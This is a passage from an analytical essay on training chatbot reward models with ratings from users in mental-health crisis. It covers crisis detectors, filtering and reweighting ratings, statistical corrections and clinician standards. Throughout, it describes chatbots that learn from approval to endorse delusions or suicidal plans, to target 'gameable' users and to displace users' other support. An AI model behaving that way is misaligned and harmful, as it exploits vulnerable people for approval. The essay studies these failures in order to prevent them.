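All four policies depend on finding the right conversations. Suppose a company has 300,000 rated conversations and 1,000 of them involve severe vulnerability. This matches the rate of one in 300 that Sharma and colleagues found in ordinary Claude traffic, though the rate among rated conversations may be different. Assume also that a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the true cases, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the rest. Then:

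- it catches 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 true cases
- it misses 100
- it wrongly flags 0.01 × 299,000 = 2,990 other conversations
- the share of its flags that are right is 900 / (900 + 2,990), or about 23%

OpenAI compares identifying people in crisis to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Catching every true case would increase the share of correct flags to only 25%. Increasing specificity, the share of ordinary conversations correctly left unflagged, to 99.9% would bring it to 75%, because nearly all the errors come from the many ordinary conversations.

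For a filter, 23% is less bad than it sounds, because wrongly deleting a conversation from a training set is far less serious than wrongly calling the police. The company would discard only 3,890 conversations, or 1.3% of its data, and the share of severe cases would fall from one in 300 to about one in 3,000.

However, both kinds of error would probably affect some groups more than others. False alarms would probably be common among novelists, nurses, bereaved people and anyone worried about a suicidal friend, and the chatbot would lose their ratings too. The 100 missed cases would probably include many people like Dana, who never mention an illness.

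### How the assumption compares with published tests

In the most relevant published test, clinicians working with Stamatis and colleagues reviewed 600 randomly chosen real Ash conversations without seeing the software's verdicts, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI judge read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings agreed. It caught all six and wrongly flagged five others, so 6 of its 11 flags (54.5%) were correct.

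That is better than 23% mainly because such content was three times as common in this sample as in the example. Because there were only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the users had all agreed to share their data for research.

Ash's built-in classifier did less well. In 20,000 conversations, it flagged 456 that the judge had also flagged and missed 80 in which clinicians then confirmed a risk. Even if all 456 were true cases, it caught 85% of a total of 536, slightly below the assumed 90%.

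Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by the health company Verily, where most of them work. They used 1,800 simulated messages. Half described a crisis, and about 91% of those stated the danger outright. The other half covered topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. A suicidal message is much easier to tell from a billing question than from a message about grief. On 794 messages from another collection, the filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%.

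The table applies the published accuracy figures to the example of 1,000 severe cases among 300,000 conversations.

| Detector and test material | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases caught | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed classifier | 90% | 99% | 900 | 2,990 | 23% |
| AI judge, real Ash conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 1,000 | about 2,500 | 28% |
| Verily filter, simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 990 | about 2,400 | 29% |
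| Verily filter, other collection | 98.2% | 85.9% | 982 | about 42,000 | 2% |
| OpenAI moderation tool, simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 419 | about 300 | 58% |

OpenAI's general moderation tool gives few false alarms but misses more than half of the crises, partly because its categories don't cover everything Verily counted as a crisis.

The Verily test also overstates accuracy on conversations because it used single messages. A filter that wrongly flags 0.8% of messages would wrongly flag about 15% of twenty-message conversations if its errors were independent (1 − 0.992²⁰). The errors probably aren't fully independent, but accuracy on single messages still can't be taken as accuracy on conversations.

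### Indirect signs

Many people in crisis don't say outright that they are in danger. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and scars, and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the built-in classifier missed the risk, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

How well a model detects indirect signs can depend heavily on its instructions. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 1,605 artificial posts that hinted at suicide. GPT-5 caught 52% when told to judge like a balanced expert and 99% when told to be extremely sensitive. Since every post was suicidal, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On a separate set of Reddit posts, about half of them from a suicide forum,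 the sensitive version's scores imply that only about 55% of its flags were right, hardly better than flagging every post.

Some people in danger show no sign of it in what they write. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

Delusions are harder still to detect, because the software has to judge whether a belief is plausible. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied chat logs donated by 19 people, many through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The software used in the study found 80% of the user messages that endorsed a delusion, and 67% of its flags were right. The three human raters who supplied the correct answers agreed only moderately with one another (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The software labelled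 about 15% of the users' messages as delusional. In ordinary traffic, where delusions are much rarer, a much smaller share of its flags would be right.

Classifiers have scored higher on easier material. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tests one that found 88% of delusion-related Reddit posts, with 94% of its flags correct. The researchers had collected equal numbers of delusion-related and other posts, and labeled each post by the forum it came from. When two people read 100 of the posts, they agreed with that label only 80% of the time.

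Human review helps with the clearest categories. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), two researchers read every user message that their software had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85%) but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%). Reading all 214 messages was feasible, but reviewing every flagged message from a commercial chatbot would be expensive and would expose the most private conversations to more people.

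Dana's first message might look like a question about a faulty router. A detector would need the rest of the conversation to identify her delusion, and would have to do so even though the chatbot kept agreeing with her.

### Why remove them at all?

The best argument for removing these ratings is that people in crisis may choose the worse answer more often than the better one. Suppose people in a severe crisis choose the better of two answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model with enough data would score the better answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. That difference is small, but more ratings would help the model learn it more reliably. If they choose the better answer only 40% of the time, the worse answer scores 0.4 points higher instead, and more ratings make the model more likely to favor it.

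Nobody has published this percentage for people in crisis, so the case for removing their ratings rests on precaution. The precaution is reasonable because a slightly less helpful reward model would make little difference to most users, while a chatbot that learns to encourage suicidal or delusional people could contribute to deaths. If the ratings do favor better responses, a developer can learn the same thing from clinicians.

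Doubtful consent is another reason to remove ratings from people in crisis. Removing Martin's conversation would respect his earlier opt-out, but only if the detector flagged it, and the company could still keep the text.

A reward model trained without ratings from people in crisis will still score answers to them. It has to generalise from everyone else's ratings, and ordinary users also tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. The scores might still improve, because a calm user is less likely than Dana to rate a message about spies highly. But a developer that deletes these ratings and adds nothing in their place is only guessing that they will.

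### What removal would lose

People in crisis know things about a chatbot's answers that calm annotators may not. In the survey for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 53 American adults described a time they turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About 79% were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% said they later used a coping skill the chatbot suggested, sought professional care or talked to someone they knew. None reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person became frustrated and went to sleep after the chatbot mostly just told them to call.

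These accounts come from people who had come through a crisis and chose to write about it, so they can't show how often chatbots help. But they suggest that people in crisis can approve of a chatbot's response and also take useful action, and that a standard referral can fail in ways an annotator might not notice. A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said that being given only a crisis number could feel like the AI "hanging up". After the 988 crisis line checked their location, one user avoided it for fear of losing privacy. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, also describes users who felt rejected by scripted refusals.

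If developers discard every rating from conversations with people in crisis, the chatbot may learn least about the people who most need it to respond well. These users would lose the influence that ratings give them over how it treats them, while people asking for recipes would keep theirs. That is a loss, even though ratings are a poor way to influence a chatbot. A user can't explain with a thumbs-down that the phone number it gave was useless because they were afraid of the police, but they could in a written account.

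Removal also requires the company to infer something about each user's mental health, and in Europe the resulting label may count as health data. In the example above, about three in four people labelled severely vulnerable would be labelled wrongly. A company could reduce the harm by running the classifier once, deleting the rating and the label together, and never attaching either to an account. A wrong label is much more serious if it stays on the user's account, especially if other parts of the company can see it.

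### Thumbs up and thumbs down

One apparent compromise is to distrust approval from people in crisis but keep their complaints. A thumbs down can reflect a real failure, such as when a suicidal user gets no help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

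Users may also give a thumbs down to a sound referral. Suppose they rate 500 answers that recommend outside help and 500 that simply agree with them. If they give a thumbs down to 30% of the referrals and 5% of the agreeing answers, a company that keeps only complaints has 150 against referrals and 25 against agreement. Training on those complaints would push the chatbot away from referrals, although 70% of the people who rated one approved of it.

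Even a complaint about being referred to outside help may be fair. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, but they differed widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals.

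Chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it. Someone who has received the same advice five times might press thumbs down because they feel unheard, and still be open to help. Chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. Many users might rate that highly, but it could keep them from other people. A developer couldn't tell from either rating how persistent a chatbot should be, and Nepal and colleagues say the right answer is still unclear.

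In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version gave up sooner. Training on users' complaints could produce this pattern, but so could many other changes, and the study can't show the cause. It also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that consumer apps may add.

Removing only approval of harmful answers leaves a similar bias. It would delete Dana's thumbs up for the answer that confirmed her belief, but keep her thumbs down for one that questioned it. If the company also deleted disapproval of sound answers, the only ratings left on answers the judge had called harmful or sound would be those that agreed with the judge. Users would then influence training mainly through borderline answers, which are the ones from which the simulated therapy chatbots may have learned to do harm.

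In severe cases, it seems safer to keep both thumbs up and thumbs down ratings out of the reward. Researchers can still use a thumbs down to decide where to look for a failure, without automatically making the model less likely to give that answer.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic doesn't say that it excludes ratings from people in crisis. On its help page about consumer data, it says it doesn't train on incognito chats or raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but it doesn't mention suicide, psychosis or any other sensitive subject. A safety flag can lead to a conversation being used in training, because Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which detects and acts against misuse. Anthropic may filter crisis conversations internally, but outsiders can't tell from this page.

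OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* says that conversations in ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions that the company launched in January 2026, "are not used to train our foundation models". Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported the same promise.

OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* makes a narrower promise than the launch announcement. It rules out training foundation models on data synced from connected health accounts, but OpenAI may still use conversations that refer to those data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. A user who remembers only the announcement could easily expect more protection than the policy gives.

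Both promises depend on where the user types or where the data come from, not on whether the user is in danger. Neither would have covered Martin, who wrote in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

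## Can the ratings be reweighted or corrected instead?

Giving vulnerable users' ratings less weight can stop a reward model from favouring harmful answers, but only if the model can't distinguish those users from others. If it can, it still learns to favour harmful answers for them, only less strongly. Most of the more elaborate statistical corrections treat raters' own choices as the standard for a good answer, and that standard may not be reliable for people in crisis.

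Removing a rating is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so reweighting relies on the same imperfect detectors as filtering.

### When the model can't tell raters apart

Suppose, with invented numbers, that many people compare two answers to similar messages. One answer endorses the user's belief or plan, and the other is careful. Vulnerable raters prefer the endorsing answer 90% of the time and other raters 30% of the time. If 10% of the raters are vulnerable, the pooled preference for endorsement is

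0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 30% = 36%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model with enough data then scores the endorsing answer about 0.6 points below the careful one.

In crisis conversations, vulnerable people may be the majority. If they make up 60% of the raters, the pooled preference for the endorsing answer is 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 30% = 66%, and that answer scores about 0.7 points above the careful one. Even with each group's preferences unchanged, the endorsing answer scores higher once vulnerable raters exceed one third of the pool.

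The company could now count each vulnerable rater's choice as a fraction w of a choice. The pooled preference in crisis conversations becomes

(0.60 × w × 90% + 0.40 × 30%) / (0.60 × w + 0.40)

| Weight on vulnerable raters (w) | Pooled preference for endorsement | Score of the endorsing answer relative to the careful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | +0.66 |
| 1/2 | 56% | +0.23 |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0 |
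| 1/4 | 46% | −0.15 |
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 |

Giving vulnerable raters any weight below one third restores the right order if the company finds all of them, but those it misses keep their full weight. The company has to find more than two thirds of them even if it gives those it finds a weight of zero, and about 89% if it gives them a weight of one quarter. A detector that caught only 52%, as GPT-5 did on indirect suicidal posts under one set of instructions, would leave the pooled preference at 55% in favour of endorsement.

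The threshold also depends on how often the other raters prefer endorsement. If they preferred it 45% of the time instead of 30%, the weight would have to fall below one twelfth. If they preferred it more than half the time, no weight would be low enough. That is a real possibility, since ordinary users in experiments also gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side.

### When the model can tell them apart

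A reward model takes the conversation as input, and Dana's messages about her router contain plenty of evidence of her state. If the model can recognise people in that state, it can learn separate scores for them, and reweighting their ratings then has very little effect. If 90% of the group choose endorsement and each choice gets a quarter of the normal weight, endorsement still gets 90% of the group's total weight. With enough data, the model learns the same advantage for endorsement, log(0.9/0.1) or about 2.2 points, at any weight above zero.

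The same cancellation occurs in DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It may also help explain why Williams and colleagues achieved so little by mixing safety data from very different conversations into the user ratings.

A developer could instead apply the weight later, to the reward itself. For conversations with vulnerable users, the chatbot's training objective would be

E[w · r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

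As before, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt, this is the sum over all possible answers of

π(y|x) · [w · r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

To find the best π, define a candidate:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(w · r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives w · r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). When this replaces w · r(x, y) in the sum, π_ref cancels and the objective becomes

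−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x)

The second term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best chatbot is π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same solution with w equal to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives the endorsing answer 10% of the time, the learned reward scores that answer 2 points higher than the careful one, and β is 0.5. At full weight, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e⁴, or about 55, raising them from 1:9 to about 6:1. The middle column of the table shows the result for several weights. The last column adds a second reward, for example from a safety model, that scores the careful answer 1 point higher.

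| Weight on the user-based reward | Endorsement, user-based reward alone | Endorsement, with the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 4% |
| 0 | 10% | 1.5% |

With user ratings alone, endorsement never falls below the chatbot's starting level of 10%. Giving the ratings a smaller positive weight weakens the push toward endorsement but can't reverse it. The chatbot improves in the last column only because of the second reward, and any weight on the ratings counteracts that reward.

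If the company trains less often on these conversations, it shrinks the reward and the penalty together, so the optimal endorsement rate stays at 86%. A negative weight would push endorsement below 10%, but it assumes that vulnerable users are always wrong, so it would also train the chatbot not to give the answer that led Martin to ring his sister.

Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding weighted rewards together. They proposed this to address repeated goodbyes and left it for future work. It would help Dana only if the helpfulness model gave low scores to answers that confirmed her belief.

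### Correcting for who chooses to rate

Statisticians have other ways to correct skewed data, and AI researchers have adapted several to preference data. The experiments described below used paid annotators, public datasets or simulated behaviour, and none reports results separately for vulnerable users.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for some users being more likely to rate than others. If one group rates one answer in ten and another rates one in twenty, each rating from the first group counts ten times and each from the second counts twenty times, so that the ratings also represent similar users who didn't rate. The method assumes that the company can estimate these probabilities from its data, and that raters and non-raters who look alike in that data have the same preferences. The second assumption fails when users don't rate an answer because it harmed them.

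Even a perfect correction for missing ratings only estimates what users prefer, which may not be what is good for them. Suppose 600 vulnerable users and 400 others see the two answers from the first example. If one in 100 vulnerable users gives a preference, compared with one in 20 of the others, the company would expect about 6 choices from the first group and 20 from the second, with 44% of the total for endorsement. Correcting for the missing ratings raises this to 66%, which accurately estimates what all 1,000 users prefer. But the uncorrected ratings had favored the better answer by luck, and the correction makes endorsement win instead.

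*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on signals like copying an answer. The paper assumes that users give a signal only if they like the answer and are inclined to react. A user who gives no signal may therefore dislike the answer, or may like it but not be inclined to react. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of each explanation, whereas the heart experiment at Meta counted every answer without a heart as a negative example.

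The experiments used three public datasets with known labels, hid some of the positive ones to imitate users who don't react, and measured how well reward models recovered the original labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain. The doubly robust method combines inverse-probability weighting with a prediction of the missing labels, so that either can make up for an error in the other.

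| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse-probability weighting did worse than no correction on one dataset, and the doubly robust method did worse on two. ImplicitRM was clearly better on all three. But in every test that varied how often people react, at least 10% of satisfied users reacted, whereas at Meta only about one message in 1,000 got a heart. ImplicitRM also treats every positive signal as proof of a real preference, so it would adjust for other users' silence but leave Dana's thumbs up uncorrected.

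### Weighting by reliability

Another approach gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that requires several people to judge the same pair of answers. The algorithm estimates the true preference for each pair, then estimates how often each annotator matches those preferences. It revises the preferences to favour the annotators who match most often, and repeats the process until the estimates barely change. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agree.

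The gains were uneven. On one dataset, with 227 annotators and 10,461 pairs, the method raised a Llama model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 on difficult questions from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the rate for a Qwen model trained on the same data fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The approach works poorly for users' ratings. Dana is usually the only person who rates the answer she received. If five people compared the same two answers and three of them shared her belief, the algorithm could treat their view as correct and rate the other two people as unreliable. It also carries a person's score from task to task, so a long record of sensible ratings on recipes would give Dana's judgment extra weight on the night when that helps her least. Many users also rate too few answers for the algorithm to score them. Even among paid annotators, Huang and colleagues found that most of the very low scores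 belonged to people who had judged only a few pairs.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids some of this by giving each comparison its own reliability, q, between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded choice is

½ + (q − ½) · m

Here m measures how strongly the model's current preference agrees with that choice, from −1 to 1. At q = 1 the choice counts normally, at q = ½ it carries no information, and below ½ it counts as evidence for the opposite answer. So this method, unlike a positive weight, can in principle teach the model the right answer from a wrong choice. But it relies on most comparisons being reliable to work out which choices to reverse. In the crisis example, 66% of choices favour endorsement, so the careful choices look like errors.

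Other models allow for careless raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models in which each annotator is assigned a number for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward. A low number means the annotator picks almost at random, so it can't represent Dana, whose choices are consistent but wrong. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for annotators who use a 0–100 scale differently, such as one who rarely goes below 70. That might help with a user who gives everything a thumbs up, but it requires a stable identifier for each rater, which Anthropic removes from feedback to protect privacy.

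A company could also look for raters who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports many of them in two public datasets. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor because the wording differed. In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

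These results show that inconsistent raters can bias a dataset as well as add noise. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a consistency check can't catch someone who misreads the question the same way every time. Dana would pass, because a fixed delusion produces very consistent ratings. An ambivalent suicidal user, who might approve of a hopeful answer and later of a hopeless one, would fail, and the check would discard both ratings. It is still unclear whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

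### Modelling the differences between raters

A reward model could represent the disagreement between raters without anyone having to decide who is right. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a rating but isn't visible to the reward model "hidden context", which can include a rater's mood or delusion, or the instructions an annotator received. The paper proves that ordinary reward models combine such ratings by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. The Borda count reflects how many people prefer an answer and largely ignores how much it matters to them.

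Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer. The developer can tell from a wide range that something unseen is dividing the raters, without recording anyone's diagnosis. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on harmless questions.

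This caution might protect Dana if the calm raters disliked the endorsing answer enough to make its lowest score very low. But vulnerable raters dislike the careful answer, so its lowest score is low too. A chatbot trained to avoid anything that some group strongly dislikes might give a vague reply that neither confirms her belief nor questions it.

Later models describe the groups in more detail. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that each choice comes from one of several hidden groups, whose shares vary with the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. Both could serve users with ordinary differences of taste better than a single average. But a more accurate model of what Dana approves of would make it easier to give her confirmation. The simulated chatbots came to target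 gameable users in the same way.

### Why protecting the worst-off group can backfire

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies a principle from social choice theory, that a society should do as well as it can for its worst-off members. It learns a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the chatbot to raise the lowest one. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) has a similar aim but doesn't use a reward model. It gives more weight during training to the group that the chatbot serves worst.

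For vulnerable users this sounds ideal, but the method measures each group's welfare by that group's own ratings. Take the invented approval rates from the earlier discussion of targeting, where independent users approved only 20% of encouraging answers and gameable users 90%. Suppose also that a careful answer really helps 80% of gameable users and an encouraging one only 10%. Leaving out the KL penalty, the outcomes are:

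| Policy | Approval, independent users | Approval, gameable users | Gameable users really helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Encouraging in 42% of all conversations | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| Encouraging with gameable users only | 80% | 90% | 10% |

When the chatbot is careful with everyone, gameable users' low approval rate makes them look badly neglected, although it is helping them as often as it can. To raise the lowest approval rate as far as possible, a chatbot that can't tell the groups apart has to encourage harm in 42% of all conversations, while one that can has to encourage the gameable users nearly all the time. Training for average approval would have kept the chatbot that can't tell them apart careful, because gameable users were only 2% of the total. Raising the lowest approval rate is meant to protect gameable users, but here it makes things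 worse for everyone.

Learning the groups' rewards from paired choices creates a further difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The zero point of each group's scale is therefore arbitrary, yet the rule requires comparing the scales to identify the worst-off group.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports another weakness of the max-min method. In a test with film reviews, where the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones, the method came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. The paper's alternative uses the whole dataset to learn the features that all groups' preferences share, and it improved win rates by up to 20% over the max-min method. It assumes that the developer knows which group each rater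 belongs to. It would give a better estimate of what a small group of people in crisis choose, but that is useful only if what they choose is good for them.

### Tracing the ratings that moved the reward

Influence functions offer a more promising approach, because they judge a rating by its effect on the reward model and don't need to know anything about the rater. The developer first collects a small set of comparisons that it trusts. It then estimates, for each training example, how the reward model's error on the trusted set would change if that example counted slightly more:

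influence = −(gradient of the trusted-set error)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's error)

A gradient describes how an error changes as the model's internal numbers change. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training error. A positive result means the example pulls the reward model away from the trusted judgments.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped about 4% of the labels to favour sycophantic answers. They then tried to find the flipped labels using a trusted set of 171 comparisons. Their method had a 71% chance of rating a randomly chosen flipped label as more harmful than a randomly chosen ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels flipped to favour long answers, the figure was 80%. Sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends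 on what the user believes.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers checked the 100 original labels that seemed to do most to favour long answers, and judged 47 wrong and 15 a tie. Among 100 random labels, 13 were wrong. The method did much better than chance, but a company that deleted every label it flagged would still lose many accurate ratings.

A trusted set of only 50 comparisons could be enough, but it has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took their trusted set from a different dataset, the chance of telling planted labels from ordinary ones fell to 62%. For crisis conversations, a company might ask clinicians to judge a few dozen pairs and use those judgments to check thousands of ratings. This could flag Dana's thumbs up and keep Martin's, even if no detector had noticed Dana's delusion.

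*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes a related approach, learning how much weight to give different training data when a reward model has a particular target. With either approach, whoever chooses the trusted or target data decides what the reward model should learn from the ratings.

### Is it fair to count some people for less?

Giving Dana's rating a quarter of the usual weight looks a lot like giving her a quarter of a vote. People with mental illness have reason to be wary of this, since a diagnosis often leads others to dismiss what they say. Ghafouri and colleagues describe alignment as partly a political question about whose judgments count as human values, and their result on harm ratings shows how much can depend on the answer.

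A rating is partly evidence and partly a vote, though, and the fair weight for each may differ. As evidence about whether an answer helped, a rating should carry as much weight as its accuracy justifies. A court can discount a witness who had a poor view without thinking any less of the witness. But when users rate how gently a chatbot speaks to them, or how often it repeats a hotline number, they are also saying how they want it to treat them, and people in crisis have at least as strong a claim to be heard on that as anyone else. A single thumbs up combines the evidence and the vote, so any weight applied to it affects both.

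Equal weights can be unfair too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their ratings makes the chatbot stop mentioning it. Suppose 80% of users each lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% each gain ten. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points per user, but 80% of users prefer that it not be mentioned. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average benefit, because comparisons don't measure how much each person gains or loses.

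People in crisis often have a great deal at stake, so a fair system should give their interests full weight, however much weight it gives their ratings. In the first example, ignoring vulnerable people's ratings entirely produced the score that was better for them.

Detection errors make the unfairness worse, because discounting the ratings of flagged users would also discount those of the many people flagged by mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and political characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency among annotators, so their findings don't support discounting ratings by category of person either.

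It would be fairer to discount a kind of judgment than a kind of person. A company could give less weight to anyone's approval of an answer that endorses a dangerous plan or an implausible accusation, whether the user is psychotic or just angry with a colleague. Dana's other ratings would keep their full weight, and she would not be left with a label after she recovered. The company would still need a way to recognise such answers without relying on the user's approval.

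## What could take the place of the rating?

For conversations with people in crisis, the most workable substitute is probably a set of specific written standards. Clinicians and people with experience of crisis would write them, and AI judges would apply them to large numbers of answers. Clinicians agree well on narrow questions, such as whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts, but poorly on how good an answer is overall. Users' later judgments and measured outcomes are closer to what matters, but they arrive slowly and miss many of the people who were harmed, so they are better for checking a standard than for training on directly.

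### Clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Some wrote ideal answers, which a model can learn to imitate, and others rated models' answers or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also writes detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and uses them to train and evaluate the model. In one published example, which resembles Dana's case, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously, tells the user that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and asks about contacting a friend or a doctor.

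Clinicians then compared a new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired answers where users showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania, 42% fewer where users depended on the chatbot emotionally, and 52% fewer where users talked about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 39% reduction could be a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The two models also differ in many other ways, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' work.

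OpenAI's experts agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of answers. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four chatbots had given to invented mental health messages. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. Although they had practised using the scale together for 90 minutes beforehand, their intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. An ICC below 0.40 usually counts as poor agreement.

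They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, slightly less about self-harm, and least about ADHD. The differences between topics were small, though, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. The strictest wanted answers to allow for users' cultural background and remind users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for setting boundaries. When the safety-minded psychiatrist gave an answer a 4 for boundaries, the strictest gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects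 neither psychiatrist's judgment.

OpenAI's figure and the psychiatrists' scores are easier to reconcile than they look, because two raters who approve most answers will often agree by chance. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two clinicians each approve 80% of answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

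kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At 74% observed agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each clinician approved only half of the answers, the same 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI hasn't published the approval rates, so outsiders can't tell which value is closer to the actual kappa. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a similar gap between agreement and kappa. An AI judge and human annotators agreed on 78 to 87% of simulated counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

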